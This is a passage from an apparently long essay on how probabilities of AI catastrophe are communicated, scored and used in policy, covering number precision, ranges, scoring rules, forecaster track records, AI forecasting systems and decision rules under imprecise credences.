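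How much a percentage persuades people depends on who states it and what it is about. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people trust quantified risks more because probabilities usually come from a grounded method. But they also say that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, people would ask for their evidence. Hubinger's figure is easier to accept without asking, because his job makes it plausible that he has evidence other people lack.

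### Exact figures and the rules of conversation

If a colleague tells you a train journey takes 49 minutes, you will probably assume she has checked the timetable, but you may not if she says 50. The philosopher Paul Grice explained such inferences by tacit rules of conversation, under which listeners expect speakers to give as much detail as the purpose requires and no more, and to say only what they have grounds for. An exact figure therefore suggests that the speaker has exact knowledge and that the detail matters, although she has said neither.

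Zhang and Schwarz (2013), in *The power of precise numbers*, tested this account. They gave 112 people in the United States the retail price of a DVD drive and asked them to guess what the retailer had paid for it. When a retailer gave the price as $30, the average guess was $8.20 below that price. When the retailer gave it as $29.75, the average guess was only $4.70 below. The two averages differed by 0.82 standard deviations (*d* = 0.82), conventionally a large effect. But when the price supposedly came from a computer program that had averaged the prices at several shops, the exact figure had no more influence than the round one (*d* = 0.1). Zhang and Schwarz's explanation is that people don't expect a program to choose its level of detail in order to tell them something.

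The extra digit also had to be relevant to affect people's guesses. In another experiment (95 people analyzed), participants learned that the basketball player ranked fifth in a league for shooting accuracy made either 50% or 50.2% of his shots. Those who saw 50.2% guessed an average of 47.3% for the eighth-ranked player, while those who saw 50% guessed 41.0% (*d* = 1.27). The extra digit made no reliable difference to guesses about the player ranked 108th.

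Janiszewski and Uy had found the basic effect earlier, in the five studies of *Precision of the anchor influences the amount of adjustment* (2008). They thought an exact number makes people use a finer mental scale, so each step away from it covers less distance. This may partly explain the effect, but it doesn't easily account for the result with the computer.

People also seem more confident when they give exact numbers. In experiments by Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer, participants rated how confident other people were in their answers to geography questions. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me*, participants judged those who gave more digits, such as 20.85 miles instead of 21, to be more confident. In a second experiment, 163 people guessed product prices with help from an audience. InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers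 = more investment confidence* reports that they preferred advice from audience members who had suggested figures like $63 rather than $60.

This preference is usually sensible. Welsh, Navarro and Begg analysed people's estimates under uncertainty and found that the more precise ones tended to be more accurate. Precision also gave information about accuracy that people's stated confidence did not. But questions about distances and prices have answers that some people know better than others. Nobody can look up the probability of AI catastrophe, so the same preference may mislead a listener here.

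The best-known p(doom) figures are round, however. Beltrama, who studies how people interpret numbers, discusses the example of someone who says "3 o'clock" when it is 2:57. Listeners allow for this rounding, and many will presumably hear Hubinger's 10% as "about a tenth". The experiments on exact figures apply more directly to results like the 16.2% mean from the 2023 survey of AI researchers, or the 12.3% that AI models gave for a global catastrophe by 2100. The decimal in 16.2% correctly describes the average of 1,321 answers, but a reader may think it describes how precisely researchers know the risk. The result with the computerized price suggests that readers might give no special weight to the extra digits in the AI models' figure. But Zhang and Schwarz's program only averaged prices, and people may treat a chatbot that explains its reasons more like a human speaker.

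Rounding doesn't remove the implication that Gold and Valentine describe. Even "10%" is much more specific than "a real chance", and a listener who expects speakers to have grounds for what they say may infer that the speaker has grounds for using a number at all. Still, rounding does ordinary readers little harm. *Round Numbers Can Sharpen Cognition* (Nguyen, Hofman and Goldstein, 2022) reports a randomized experiment in which people who had read news stories with round numbers later came closer to the true values than people who had read the exact numbers.

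### Khan's 15%

Lina Khan, a former chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, gave her p(doom) as about 15% and presented this as optimism. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) treated similar figures as alarming. It reported that the makers of AI see a one-in-ten or perhaps one-in-five chance of disaster, then urged readers to "stop and soak that in".

Listeners can understand Khan's estimate correctly and still find it either hopeful or terrifying, because a percentage gives the size of a chance and they have to supply the comparison that makes it large or small. Her estimate sounds hopeful to someone comparing it with those of prominent people in the debate who put the risk above 80%, and terrifying to someone comparing it with the risk of flying on an airline.

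Words often supply that comparison. According to Dhami and Mandel, "a small chance" draws attention to the event happening, while "unlikely" draws attention to its not happening, even when people assign the two phrases similar numbers. Bare numbers tend to work like "a small chance". A plain "15% chance of doom" may therefore push listeners slightly towards alarm, and Khan had to add the optimism in words. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, expressed both attitudes without a number. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman that the underlying risk was "actually pretty high", but that he was optimistic about p(doom) because he expects people to rally against a danger as it grows.

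The setting matters too. *Context, precision, and social perception* compared how people judge a speaker who says "forty-nine minutes", "about fifty minutes" or "fifty minutes". The impression made by the plain round number varied the most. This fits the contrast Axios drew between how 10% sounds inside a laboratory and outside one.

### How people read ranges and words

Some critics hope that a range would make the speaker's uncertainty obvious, and to some extent it does. Dhami and Mandel report that people see someone who gives a range as "not sure", and the wider the range, the less sure the speaker seems. Giving a range doesn't seem to make speakers much less credible at first, since studies have found no initial difference between people who use words, exact numbers and ranges.

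People disagree about what a range means. Some think the middle values are the most likely, a few think the two ends are, and others think all the values are equally likely. These differences remain even when the researchers say that the midpoint is the best estimate. Some people believe the upper limit is the correct value, and others base their decisions only on the lower limit. A listener who hears Hinton's "10% to 20%" could therefore take it to mean 10%, 15% or 20%. Journalists can also reduce a range to one number. Shendruk lists Elon Musk's p(doom) as 10% to 30%, whereas Axios wrote only that he had put the risk "as high as 20%".

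A range is an especially poor way to convey an imprecise credence to people unfamiliar with the concept. Many listeners will look for the most likely value in the range, and so supply the point estimate the speaker refused to give. Ranges can also delay decisions. In one study, nearly half of the participants who received a range waited for more information, even though they also had a best estimate and waiting was costly.

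People misread words even more than percentages. Dhami and Mandel cite a study in which the meaning some physicians gave to "possible" spanned 63 percentage points. People also tend to overestimate small chances described in words. International organizations have tried to standardize such terms, with limited success. When the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, puts numerical ranges in brackets after its probability terms, the share of readers who interpret them as intended rises from 28% to 54%.

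Gold's advice to warn people without numbers would help avoid the implication he dislikes, because a phrase like "a small but serious chance" is less likely to suggest a calculation. But listeners would have to guess how large the speaker thinks the danger is. *The Power of Numeric Evidence in Science Communication*, another review, concludes that numbers can improve people's understanding and make them less likely to overestimate a risk. A vague warning might frighten some listeners more than "10%" would.

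Dhami and Mandel prefer exact numbers for important decisions but allow that a range may be the best option when an exact figure would misrepresent what the speaker knows. The probability of AI catastrophe looks like such a case. The speaker should still say what kind of range she means, because listeners interpret an unexplained range in many different ways.

### Whether admitting uncertainty lowers trust

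A speaker may leave out the uncertainty for fear of losing people's trust. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments, with 5,780 people in total, on whether stating uncertainty reduces trust. In the first, 1,122 participants read about unemployment in the United Kingdom, tigers in India or global temperatures. Some saw only a single figure, such as 1,484,000 people out of work. Others also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence saying the true figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

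Adding the range made no significant difference to trust in the figure, which averaged 4.52 on a seven-point scale without it and 4.31 with it. The sentence lowered trust to 3.51. The team later combined the results of their four online experiments, with the effects measured in standard deviations:

| Effect of adding uncertainty to a single figure | As a numerical range | In words |
|---|---|---|
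| How uncertain the figure seems | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the figure | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

Lower trust in the figure isn't necessarily a bad result, since AI Impacts' *Paper Summary* observes that people should be less confident in a number once they learn that it is uncertain. A speaker has more reason to worry about losing listeners' trust in her, and giving a numerical range had almost no effect on that.

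The fifth experiment used a live article on the BBC News website in October 2019. Some of the 1,531 readers saw an unemployment rate of 3.9%, and others saw "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". The range made the figure seem slightly more uncertain (*d* = 0.19) without affecting trust in the figure or the statisticians. Adding only the word "estimated" had no clear effect, so a speaker who says "I'd estimate 10%" probably hasn't made it clear that the number is a guess.

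In the third experiment, adding a wide range to a central figure (116,000, with limits of 17,000 and 215,000) did not significantly reduce trust in the number, but replacing the figure with the range did. In the second, doubling or halving the width of a range did not significantly change how uncertain the figure seemed. Readers who don't know what width is normal for a subject may notice that there is uncertainty without grasping how much.

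These experiments all used official statistics about the past or present, which come from measurements with known margins of error. None of the studies cited here tested figures for AI risk. A range would plausibly do no more harm to trust in Hinton than it did to trust in the statisticians. But admitting that no method exists is more damaging than giving an ordinary margin of error, and the experiments don't show how listeners would react to that admission.

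### The speaker's share of the blame

People are usually right to treat a specific answer as an informed one, so they can hardly be blamed for treating an AI researcher's percentage that way. Unlike the researcher, they don't know where the number came from. A senior employee of an AI company can foresee that strangers will take a figure in a public post for a professional finding, and can say in one short sentence that it is a guess. Hubinger's "I personally think" made clear whose opinion it was, but not how he had formed it. If a probability only reports the speaker's own uncertainty, he was not lying, but he could still have done more to prevent the misunderstanding.

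Speakers are only partly responsible for how their numbers are understood. Valentine, who suggests several fuller wordings, concedes that an explicit disclaimer usually gets lost when people quote the number out of context. Hinton has called his figure a wild guess, yet Axios reported in September 2026 that he "has estimated" a 10% to 20% chance of extinction, without mentioning that it was a guess. In such cases, most of the blame belongs to the journalist. Anne Marthe van der Bles, quoted in the Nuffield Foundation's *Uncertainty about facts can be reported without damaging public trust in news*, warns that the media often report very uncertain estimates as absolutes, and that people may resent this if they feel misled. Someone who feels tricked by a figure like 10% may also stop taking the danger seriously.

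Hubinger works on the alignment problem for a living, so his worry is some evidence of danger, even though it can't establish whether the chance of catastrophe is 5% or 10%. Shendruk calls p(doom) "a meaningless prediction" because it isn't based on data. Criticism like this can lead a reader to conclude, wrongly, that Hubinger's opinion is worth nothing.

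## Whether an exact figure or a range can be checked against events

People who prefer exact figures often say that a number lets others catch the speaker's mistakes. Nobody can mark "a serious risk" right or wrong. Comparing hundreds of percentages with what later happened is possible, but it requires a scoring rule, a formula that grades a probability forecast once the outcome is known.

The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The *logarithmic score* is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. In these versions both scores are penalties, so lower is better. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 5% chance and another gives it 20%.

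| Forecast | Brier, event does not happen | Brier, event happens | Log, event does not happen | Log, event happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| 20% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.22 | 1.61 |

If the event does not happen, the 5% forecaster scores better under both rules. That is weak evidence that 5% was the better forecast, because the 20% forecaster also thought the event would probably not happen. If you began by thinking that one of the two figures was right and that each was equally likely, you should now give 5% a 54% chance of being right. It takes many events to learn more. If one forecaster said 5% and the other said 20% on each of 100 such questions, and 20 of the events happened, their average Brier penalties would be about 0.18 and 0.16 respectively.

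A scoring rule is *proper* if a forecaster expects to do best by reporting her true credence, and *strictly proper* if she expects to do worse with any other report. The Brier score is strictly proper. A forecaster with credence *p* who reports *q* expects a penalty of *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which simplifies to *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². Her report doesn't affect the first term, and the second term is zero only when *q* equals *p*.

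Many reasonable-looking formulas fail this test. If the penalty were the plain difference between forecast and outcome, without the square, someone with a credence of 10% would expect a penalty of 0.18 for saying 10% and only 0.10 for saying 0%. Under that rule, anyone with a credence below 50% would do best to report 0%.

### Why ranges resist scoring

Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 20% to 80%. One way to score her is to use whichever value in the range is closest to the outcome. Under this rule, a range of 0% to 100% gets a perfect score whether it rains or not, so every forecaster would report that range.

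Scoring her by the value furthest from the outcome has the opposite effect. Whether or not the event happens, her honest range then gets a Brier penalty of 0.64 and an exact 50% gets 0.25, so she would score better by pretending to be more precise than she is. If the scorer uses the midpoint, her range and an exact 50% always get the same score, so she has no reason to report the width honestly.

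*Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities* (Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, 2011) showed that no strictly proper scoring rule exists for ranges if the score has to be an ordinary number and similar forecasts have to get similar scores. A fuller version appeared in 2012.

A simple case shows why. Imagine changing a forecast gradually from 10–30% to 20–40%. You can raise the upper limit first, passing through 10–40%, or the lower limit first, passing through 20–30%. The two routes have no range in common except at their ends. Now consider the penalty for each range if the event happens. It changes smoothly along both routes, from its value for 10–30% to its value for 20–40%, so both routes pass through every value in between. Some range on one route must therefore carry the same penalty as a different range on the other. (If the penalties at the two ends are equal, the ends themselves are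 such a pair.)

If these two ranges also receive equal penalties when the event does not happen, the score can't distinguish them. If one receives a higher penalty, nobody has a reason to report that range, even someone who believes it. Exact forecasts avoid this problem because the only way to move from 10% to 20% is through the figures in between.

Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, in *Scoring imprecise credences*, used a slightly more general version of the theorem in 2016 against James Joyce, whose argument for imprecise credences rests on fitting belief to the evidence. Joyce also holds that beliefs are rational in virtue of their accuracy. According to Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, the following conditions cannot all hold if some rational beliefs are ranges:

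- *Extensionality*: the inaccuracy of a belief depends only on the belief and on whether the proposition is true.
- *Continuity*: very similar beliefs are similarly inaccurate.
- *Quantifiability*: a single number, zero or higher, gives the inaccuracy of each belief.
- *Admissibility*: if one belief is at least as accurate as another whatever happens, nobody can count the other as rational without counting the first as rational too.
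- *Strict immodesty*: on grounds of accuracy, a rational person finds only her own belief rational.

Joyce would relax quantifiability, while Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler would drop strict immodesty, which requires a rational person to find every belief but her own irrational. They find this too demanding, since it seems harsh that Jules, who is 90% confident of rain, and Jim, who is 90.1% confident, must each find the other irrational. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler would require only that a rational person's own belief be among those she finds rational. This weaker requirement has an important drawback for someone grading forecasts, because a forecaster may then expect to do just as well by reporting a range she doesn't believe.

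The philosophers Richard Pettigrew and Hannes Leitgeb said that the theorem was a further reason to reject imprecise credences. Their conclusion assumes that accuracy is what makes beliefs rational. Someone who thinks that beliefs should match the evidence can reply that the theorem is about how beliefs are scored, and that a belief can fit the evidence even if no scoring formula rewards people for reporting it.

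As summarized in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025), a related 2017 result by Miriam Schoenfield shows that any continuous rule for ranges either degenerates or fails at calibration in natural decision settings. (A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, about 20% of the events she calls 20% likely happen.) Singh and colleagues call a rule proper only if an honest report is expected to score at least as well as any alternative under every probability in the forecaster's set. They prove that any such rule must give all forecasts the same score, which makes it useless.

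The committee from White's coin case helps explain this. If someone's credence is the range from 0 to 1, one committee member is at 20%, and that member must expect the full range to score at least as well as an exact 20%. But the rule must also work for a person whose credence is exactly 20%, and she must expect the exact figure to score at least as well as the range. Both can be true only if they expect the two reports to tie. The same holds for members at every other probability, and a rule can produce all these ties only if its scores don't depend on what people report.

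### Paying for a range that somebody acts on

Singh and colleagues get around their own theorem by including the person who will use the forecast. For example, an official must choose the height of a flood barrier, and a forecaster has a credence of 10% to 30% in a flood. The official tells her how he will turn a range into a decision, perhaps by averaging over it or planning for the worst case. He then pays her a fixed fee plus a share of any gain from the decision.

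This gives her no reason to lie, but not enough reason to report her real range. If she knows the official always uses the midpoint, she will earn as much by reporting exactly 20%, or a range from 5% to 35%, as by reporting the real one.

The solution is for the official to announce only the chances of various weightings of the two ends, and to draw one after she has reported. If she reports 10–30% and the draw puts all the weight on the lower end, he acts on 10%. If it puts three-quarters of the weight on the upper end, he acts on 25%. If she reported an exact 20%, he would act on 20% whatever he drew. Any draw except equal weights would give a different figure when applied to her real range, so the barrier he chose would look wrong to her. She therefore expects to earn most by reporting exactly 10–30%.

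The method works only if several conditions hold. The official must have some chance of drawing each weighting. Each exact probability must have a single best action that differs from the best action for any other, as with a barrier of adjustable height. The forecaster must know what the official wants, and she must judge her prospects by the weighting he draws, although her own beliefs contain no weights. Somebody must also be able to observe the outcome and pay her.

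A Bayesian who thinks probabilities should be exact might point out that the official always acts on an exact probability, and the lottery only determines which one. Singh and colleagues have found a way to reward an honest range, but a stranger still can't grade that range by comparing it with events. When Hinton told an interviewer "10% to 20%", there was no official, barrier or lottery.

### Extinction and other rare events

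Exact figures lose much of their advantage when the event is human extinction, because nobody can score a forecast of extinction that comes true. Suppose your credence in extinction by 2100 is 10%. You can receive a penalty only if humanity survives, and you can avoid it by reporting zero. A scoring rule that is proper for forecasts of rain, meaning that you expect the best score when you report your true credence, is therefore improper for forecasts of extinction.

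Extinction forecasts can be scored only if people survive, so the forecasters who said 0% will rank highest in any scoring. This would be very little evidence against the others. Survival is only 1.11 times as likely if the chance of extinction was 0% as if it was 10%.

A catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity would normally leave survivors who could score the forecasts, but it takes a very large number of forecasts to detect that a forecaster overstates small probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* with two imaginary forecasters, F and G, who judge different sets of events. The true probabilities in both sets are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and both forecasters know them exactly. F reports them all correctly. G does the same but never goes below 1%, so he gives a one-in-a-million event a 1% chance.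 For F to have a 95% chance of the better score, each of them would have to make about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic rule, or a trillion under the Brier rule.

These numbers are so large because G's habit rarely matters and costs him little when it does. If ε is his floor of 0.01, he differs from F only on a fraction ε of the events. On those, F's average advantage is on the order of ε under the logarithmic rule and ε² under the Brier rule. Averaged over all the events, it shrinks to about ε² and ε³, or one part in 10,000 and one in a million. Luck affects the scores far more, since their variance is about 0.1. The effect of luck on an average of *N* scores falls only with the square root of *N*, so *N* has to be around 1/ε⁴ or 1/ε⁶. (Including the constant factors that this estimate leaves out gives about 2 billion and 2 trillion.)

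Much of the difficulty comes from how the example is set up. If F and G forecast the *same* events, their scores are identical wherever the true probability is 1% or more, and nearly all the luck cancels out. About a hundred thousand forecasts would be enough under either rule.

The even spread of probabilities matters at least as much, because it means that 99 in every 100 questions don't test for G's fault. Anyone who suspects him of having a floor can test for one by asking him only about very unlikely events. If he says 1% to 300 independent questions and none of the events happens, his figures look doubtful, because if they were right, the chance of that would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or just under 5%. So Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they call this kind of overestimation "simply empirically undetectable".

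You would need about 30,000 questions to detect a forecaster who says one in 10,000 when the true probability is one in a million. Even a perfect result would only measure how well the forecaster predicts the kinds of event you asked about, such as bank failures or earthquakes. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of an election forecaster with an excellent record who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. His election record is no reason to believe him. The lack of comparable past events seems to be a bigger obstacle to checking forecasts of AI catastrophe than the number of questions that small probabilities require.

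They also argue that scoring rules push estimates up. Under the logarithmic rule, anyone who gives 0% to an event that then happens gets an infinite penalty, which is a major reason the forecasting site Metaculus uses the rule. They infer that a forecaster who is unsure of a small probability should report the high end of her range.

This doesn't quite follow. Suppose the forecaster gives equal weight to 0.1% and 5%. Her expected logarithmic penalty is 0.177 if she reports 0.1% and 0.126 if she reports 5%, so erring upwards is indeed safer. But the penalty is lowest, at 0.119, if she reports the average, 2.55%. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a footnote that proper scores reward the mean of a forecaster's distribution, and say that the median may be closer to what we think of as her true belief. But she should bet on the mean, as with the machines of unknown quality, so reporting it is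 hardly an exaggeration.

### Scoring people on each other's forecasts or on smaller harms

Researchers can't wait until 2100 to score forecasts, so they have looked for something they can score sooner. In *reciprocal scoring*, forecasters earn rewards for predicting what other forecasters will say. The 2022 tournament used this for its long-range questions. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the method produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring in tests on questions such as the effects of COVID policies.

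The idea is that if everyone works hard on a question, their answers should gather around the truth, so trying to find the truth is the best way to predict the others' answers. This works only if more effort brings people closer to the right answer and they have no easier way to guess what the others will say. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that either condition holds for AI. Forecasters have little evidence to find, however hard they work, and they can now base their guesses on the published medians of the 2022 tournament. A participant who privately believes the probability is 15% but expects everyone else to repeat the earlier median of 3% will earn more by saying 3%. Later forecasts could then move closer together even if nobody has learned anything about AI.

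Forecasts of smaller harms can be checked against real outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute asks the AI models in its AIRO project about epidemics, cyberattacks and incidents caused by misaligned AI, over periods as short as six months. An event can reach a given level of severity through deaths, illness or economic damage, with $220 billion in damage counting the same as 100,000 deaths. Forecasters could build a track record on the more common of these events within a few years.

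Such a record would help show who understands present-day AI incidents. It would be weaker evidence of who is right on p(doom), because the two camps mostly disagree about what happens after the smaller incidents. The Forecasting Research Institute examined this in its adversarial collaboration, where sceptical and concerned participants looked for events by 2030 that would bring their views closer together. The median pair of participants differed by 22.7 percentage points on the probability of an existential catastrophe. They expected one of the best indicators they found to narrow the gap by about 1.2 points, so they could still be more than 21 points apart after seeing the result in 2030.

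### Track records on AI progress

Forecasts of AI progress are easier to score. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares predictions with outcomes for the 38 of 172 questions in the 2022 tournament that have known answers. AI did far better than most participants expected on three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. It also reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025.

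| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four outcomes aren't independent, because all of them depend on how fast language models improved. Multiplying each column as if they were independent makes the four together about 65 times as likely on the experts' figures as on the superforecasters', but the true ratio is probably much closer to the factor of two to four that separates the groups on any single question.

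The experts were too optimistic about green technology. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters predicted $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50. Across all resolved questions, experts working in their own fields and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. Both did much better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters in both groups did no better than simple formulas that assumed no change or extended the current trend.

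Those formulas did well partly because many questions asked about unlikely events that didn't happen. The "nothing changes" formula puts the probability of extinction at zero, and no one could ever observe that forecast to be wrong, because extinction would leave no one to check it.

The Forecasting Research Institute also looked for a link between participants' accuracy on the resolved short-range questions and their beliefs about existential risk. The correlations were all close to zero. If the most accurate participants had leaned clearly towards high or low estimates, outsiders would have had some reason to lean the same way.

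Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares forecasts with the following 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts also underestimated it. AI company leaders slightly overestimated it, and anyone who assumed that their six-month predictions would take six to 18 months to come true would have done well.

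Todd's forecasts were among the bolder ones on the LEAP panel. He expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, some of the most famous in mathematics. Todd gave AI a 7% chance of solving one of the prize problems by the end of 2027. In September 2026 OpenAI published its AI's solution to one of them.

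He chose which forecasts to discuss and didn't grade them all with a scoring rule, so this is an informal comparison. Many of the misses also share a cause. Forecasters in early 2025 couldn't tell whether the faster AI progress that began in 2024 would last. Some forecasts held up, including the common view that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. Others overestimated progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* discusses predictions that AI would score close to 90% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, but the best results were nearer 80%.

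Still, superforecasters underestimated AI progress both in the 2022 tournament and in Todd's comparison, which is some reason to raise their p(doom), though perhaps only slightly. Suppose a forecaster gives catastrophe by 2050 a 5% chance if progress is rapid and a 1% chance if it is slow, which are the LEAP experts' median estimates. If she first thinks rapid and slow progress are equally likely, her overall estimate is 3%. If she then becomes 80% sure of rapid progress, it rises only to 4.2%. Her overall estimate depends much more on the 5% and 1% figures, which can't be checked against her record of forecasting benchmarks.

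Estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe depend on how governments, companies and the public respond, and people who are good at forecasting AI have a poorer record of predicting those responses. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, discusses *What 2026 Looks Like*, Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario. Kokotajlo correctly expected text predictors to turn into chatbots and then into agents, and most of his technical predictions held up, but most of his predictions about politics, geopolitics and culture did not. Nardo thinks these non-technical areas will increasingly determine how AI turns out.

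### AI systems as forecasters

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. ForecastBench, the institute's forecasting test, takes some questions from regularly updated data such as share prices and others from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The leading system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on the market questions.

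Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes this in *Not So Fast*. The human forecasts date from July 2024, when the superforecasters worked largely alone and seldom updated their answers. They normally work in teams, which do better than individuals. The company also suspects that AI systems copy the market. One earlier model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices the testers showed it.

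*The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) found more support for that suspicion. By August 2026, ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters, and none of those with enough results on market questions had reliably beaten the market price supplied with the question. The superforecasters' median didn't reliably beat it either, so the result doesn't count especially against AI forecasters.

A separate contest addresses the complaint about old human forecasts. Every season, Metaculus has a team of ten professional forecasters compete with AI systems on new questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals finished only 0.26 points per question ahead of a team of the ten best AI systems, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, they had led by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still did better than every individual AI system.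 The best AI systems and the best people now seem about equally good at short-range questions.

de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, explains how the AI systems caught up. De Neufville, who works with a company that makes such systems, had written a year earlier that they couldn't compete with the best humans. He now thinks that their great advantage is the capacity for research. In half an hour they can do work that would take him a week, such as reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic, and they can base almost every part of a forecast on historical frequencies. That makes the skill less likely to carry over to AI catastrophe, which has no historical frequency to look up.

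Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, asks how the models' skill declines on less familiar kinds of question, such as conditional ones (for example, how likely a stock market crash is if a certain party wins the election). In tests by the Forecasting Research Institute about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Specialists told Alexander that the systems have probably improved but are still behind top superforecasters.

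AIRO relies on models' ability to adjust their estimates when given a new assumption. When the Forecasting Research Institute had each model assume that AI capabilities would advance faster by March 2027 than it had forecast, each model's estimate of the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 rose, and the group's estimate rose by a factor of 1.42. Nobody has yet shown that models make such adjustments well.

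Forecasting what a policy would *cause* is harder still. A country might restrict AI only after a frightening accident, so restrictions could be associated with danger even if they reduce it. Nobody can rerun history without the restrictions to find out. Alexander reports that the institute is therefore testing models on Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and replay from there many times. This could show how much worse models are at causal questions than at ordinary ones, if the difference is similar in the game and the real world.

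Forecasters have also done poorly on AI progress. Alexander writes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. A single 5% event happening is weak evidence of poor calibration, since one in twenty such events should happen even for a perfectly calibrated forecaster, but repeated surprises in the same direction are stronger evidence.

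The Forecasting Research Institute calls automated forecasting a "promising supplement" to asking people, and says only that the ForecastBench results give some basis for trusting the models. The benchmark's first results arrive within weeks, while some of AIRO's forecasts run to 2100.

AI forecasters can answer far more questions than a human panel would, which could eventually matter a great deal for forecasting rare events. Researchers could put the same hundred thousand questions about unlikely events to several models and find out which ones, like G, rarely give probabilities below 1%, even when they should. If a model didn't have this problem, its estimate of 0.5% for a bank failure would deserve more trust, and perhaps a 0.5% estimate for an AI catastrophe would deserve a little more too.

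Even then, equally skilled models could disagree about catastrophe, as AIRO's models already do. If AI causes no global catastrophe by 2050, Opus 5's estimate of 1.5% will score better than GPT-6 Astra's 7.5%, but that outcome is only 1.06 times as likely under the lower estimate as under the higher one.

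## Deciding on AI policy with a number, a range or neither

Nobody will know before 2050 whether Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra made the better forecast, but governments have to make decisions about AI long before then. Defenders of exact figures say officials need them for these decisions. To compare the cost of a policy with the harm it would prevent, an official has to multiply that harm by a probability, which she can't do with a phrase like "a serious risk".

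Suppose a hypothetical policy costs 1 unit and removes a tenth of the risk of a catastrophe that would cost 500 units. If the probability of catastrophe without the policy is *p*, the policy prevents an expected loss of 0.1 × *p* × 500, or 50*p*. This exceeds the policy's cost when *p* is above 2%. At 0.4%, the policy prevents an expected loss of 0.2 units, for a net loss of 0.8. At 6%, it prevents an expected loss of 3 units, for a net gain of 2.

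The official only needs to know whether the probability is above or below 2%, and she can learn that as well from a range of 3% to 40% as from a single figure of 12%. If the same reduction in risk cost 0.1 units, it would be worth adopting at any probability above 0.2%. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor ask what difference it makes if policymakers believe the risk is 1% rather than 0.01%, since both sound low. It matters a lot for the cheaper policy, which prevents an expected loss of 0.5 units at 1% but only 0.005 units at 0.01%.

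The threshold also depends on how well the policy works. If the policy removed only a fiftieth of the risk, it would be worth adopting only if the probability of catastrophe were above 10%, so the official would have to reject it even at 6%. As a reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay observes, a policymaker needs an estimate of the policy's effects, which p(doom) doesn't provide.

Now suppose the official can say only that the probability is between 0.4% and 6%. The policy's expected result then ranges from a loss of 0.8 units to a gain of 2 units. A precise Bayesian would weight the possible values. If she thinks 0.4% and 6% are equally likely to be the better-informed figure, her probability is 3.2%, and she should expect the policy to gain 0.6 units.

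Her uncertainty still matters if she can wait. A study that revealed which figure was right would let her adopt the policy at 6% and drop it at 0.4%, for an average gain of 1 unit. The study is therefore worth up to 0.4 units to her, less any loss from the delay. It would be worth nothing to an official whose 3.2% estimate could not change. So even someone who believes in exact credences can need more than the exact figure to decide well.

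### Three rules for a range

An official with an imprecise credence has no weights for averaging expected losses across her range, so she needs another decision rule. The main candidate rules are easiest to tell apart if we add a third option, a half measure that costs 0.5 units and removes 4% of the risk. The table shows each option's expected loss, including its cost, at the two ends of the range.

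| Option | Expected loss at 0.4% | Expected loss at 6% | Maximality | E-admissibility | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 2.00 | 30.0 | Allowed | Allowed | Rejected |
| Half measure | 2.42 | 29.3 | Allowed | Rejected | Rejected |
| Full policy | 2.80 | 28.0 | Allowed | Allowed | Chosen |

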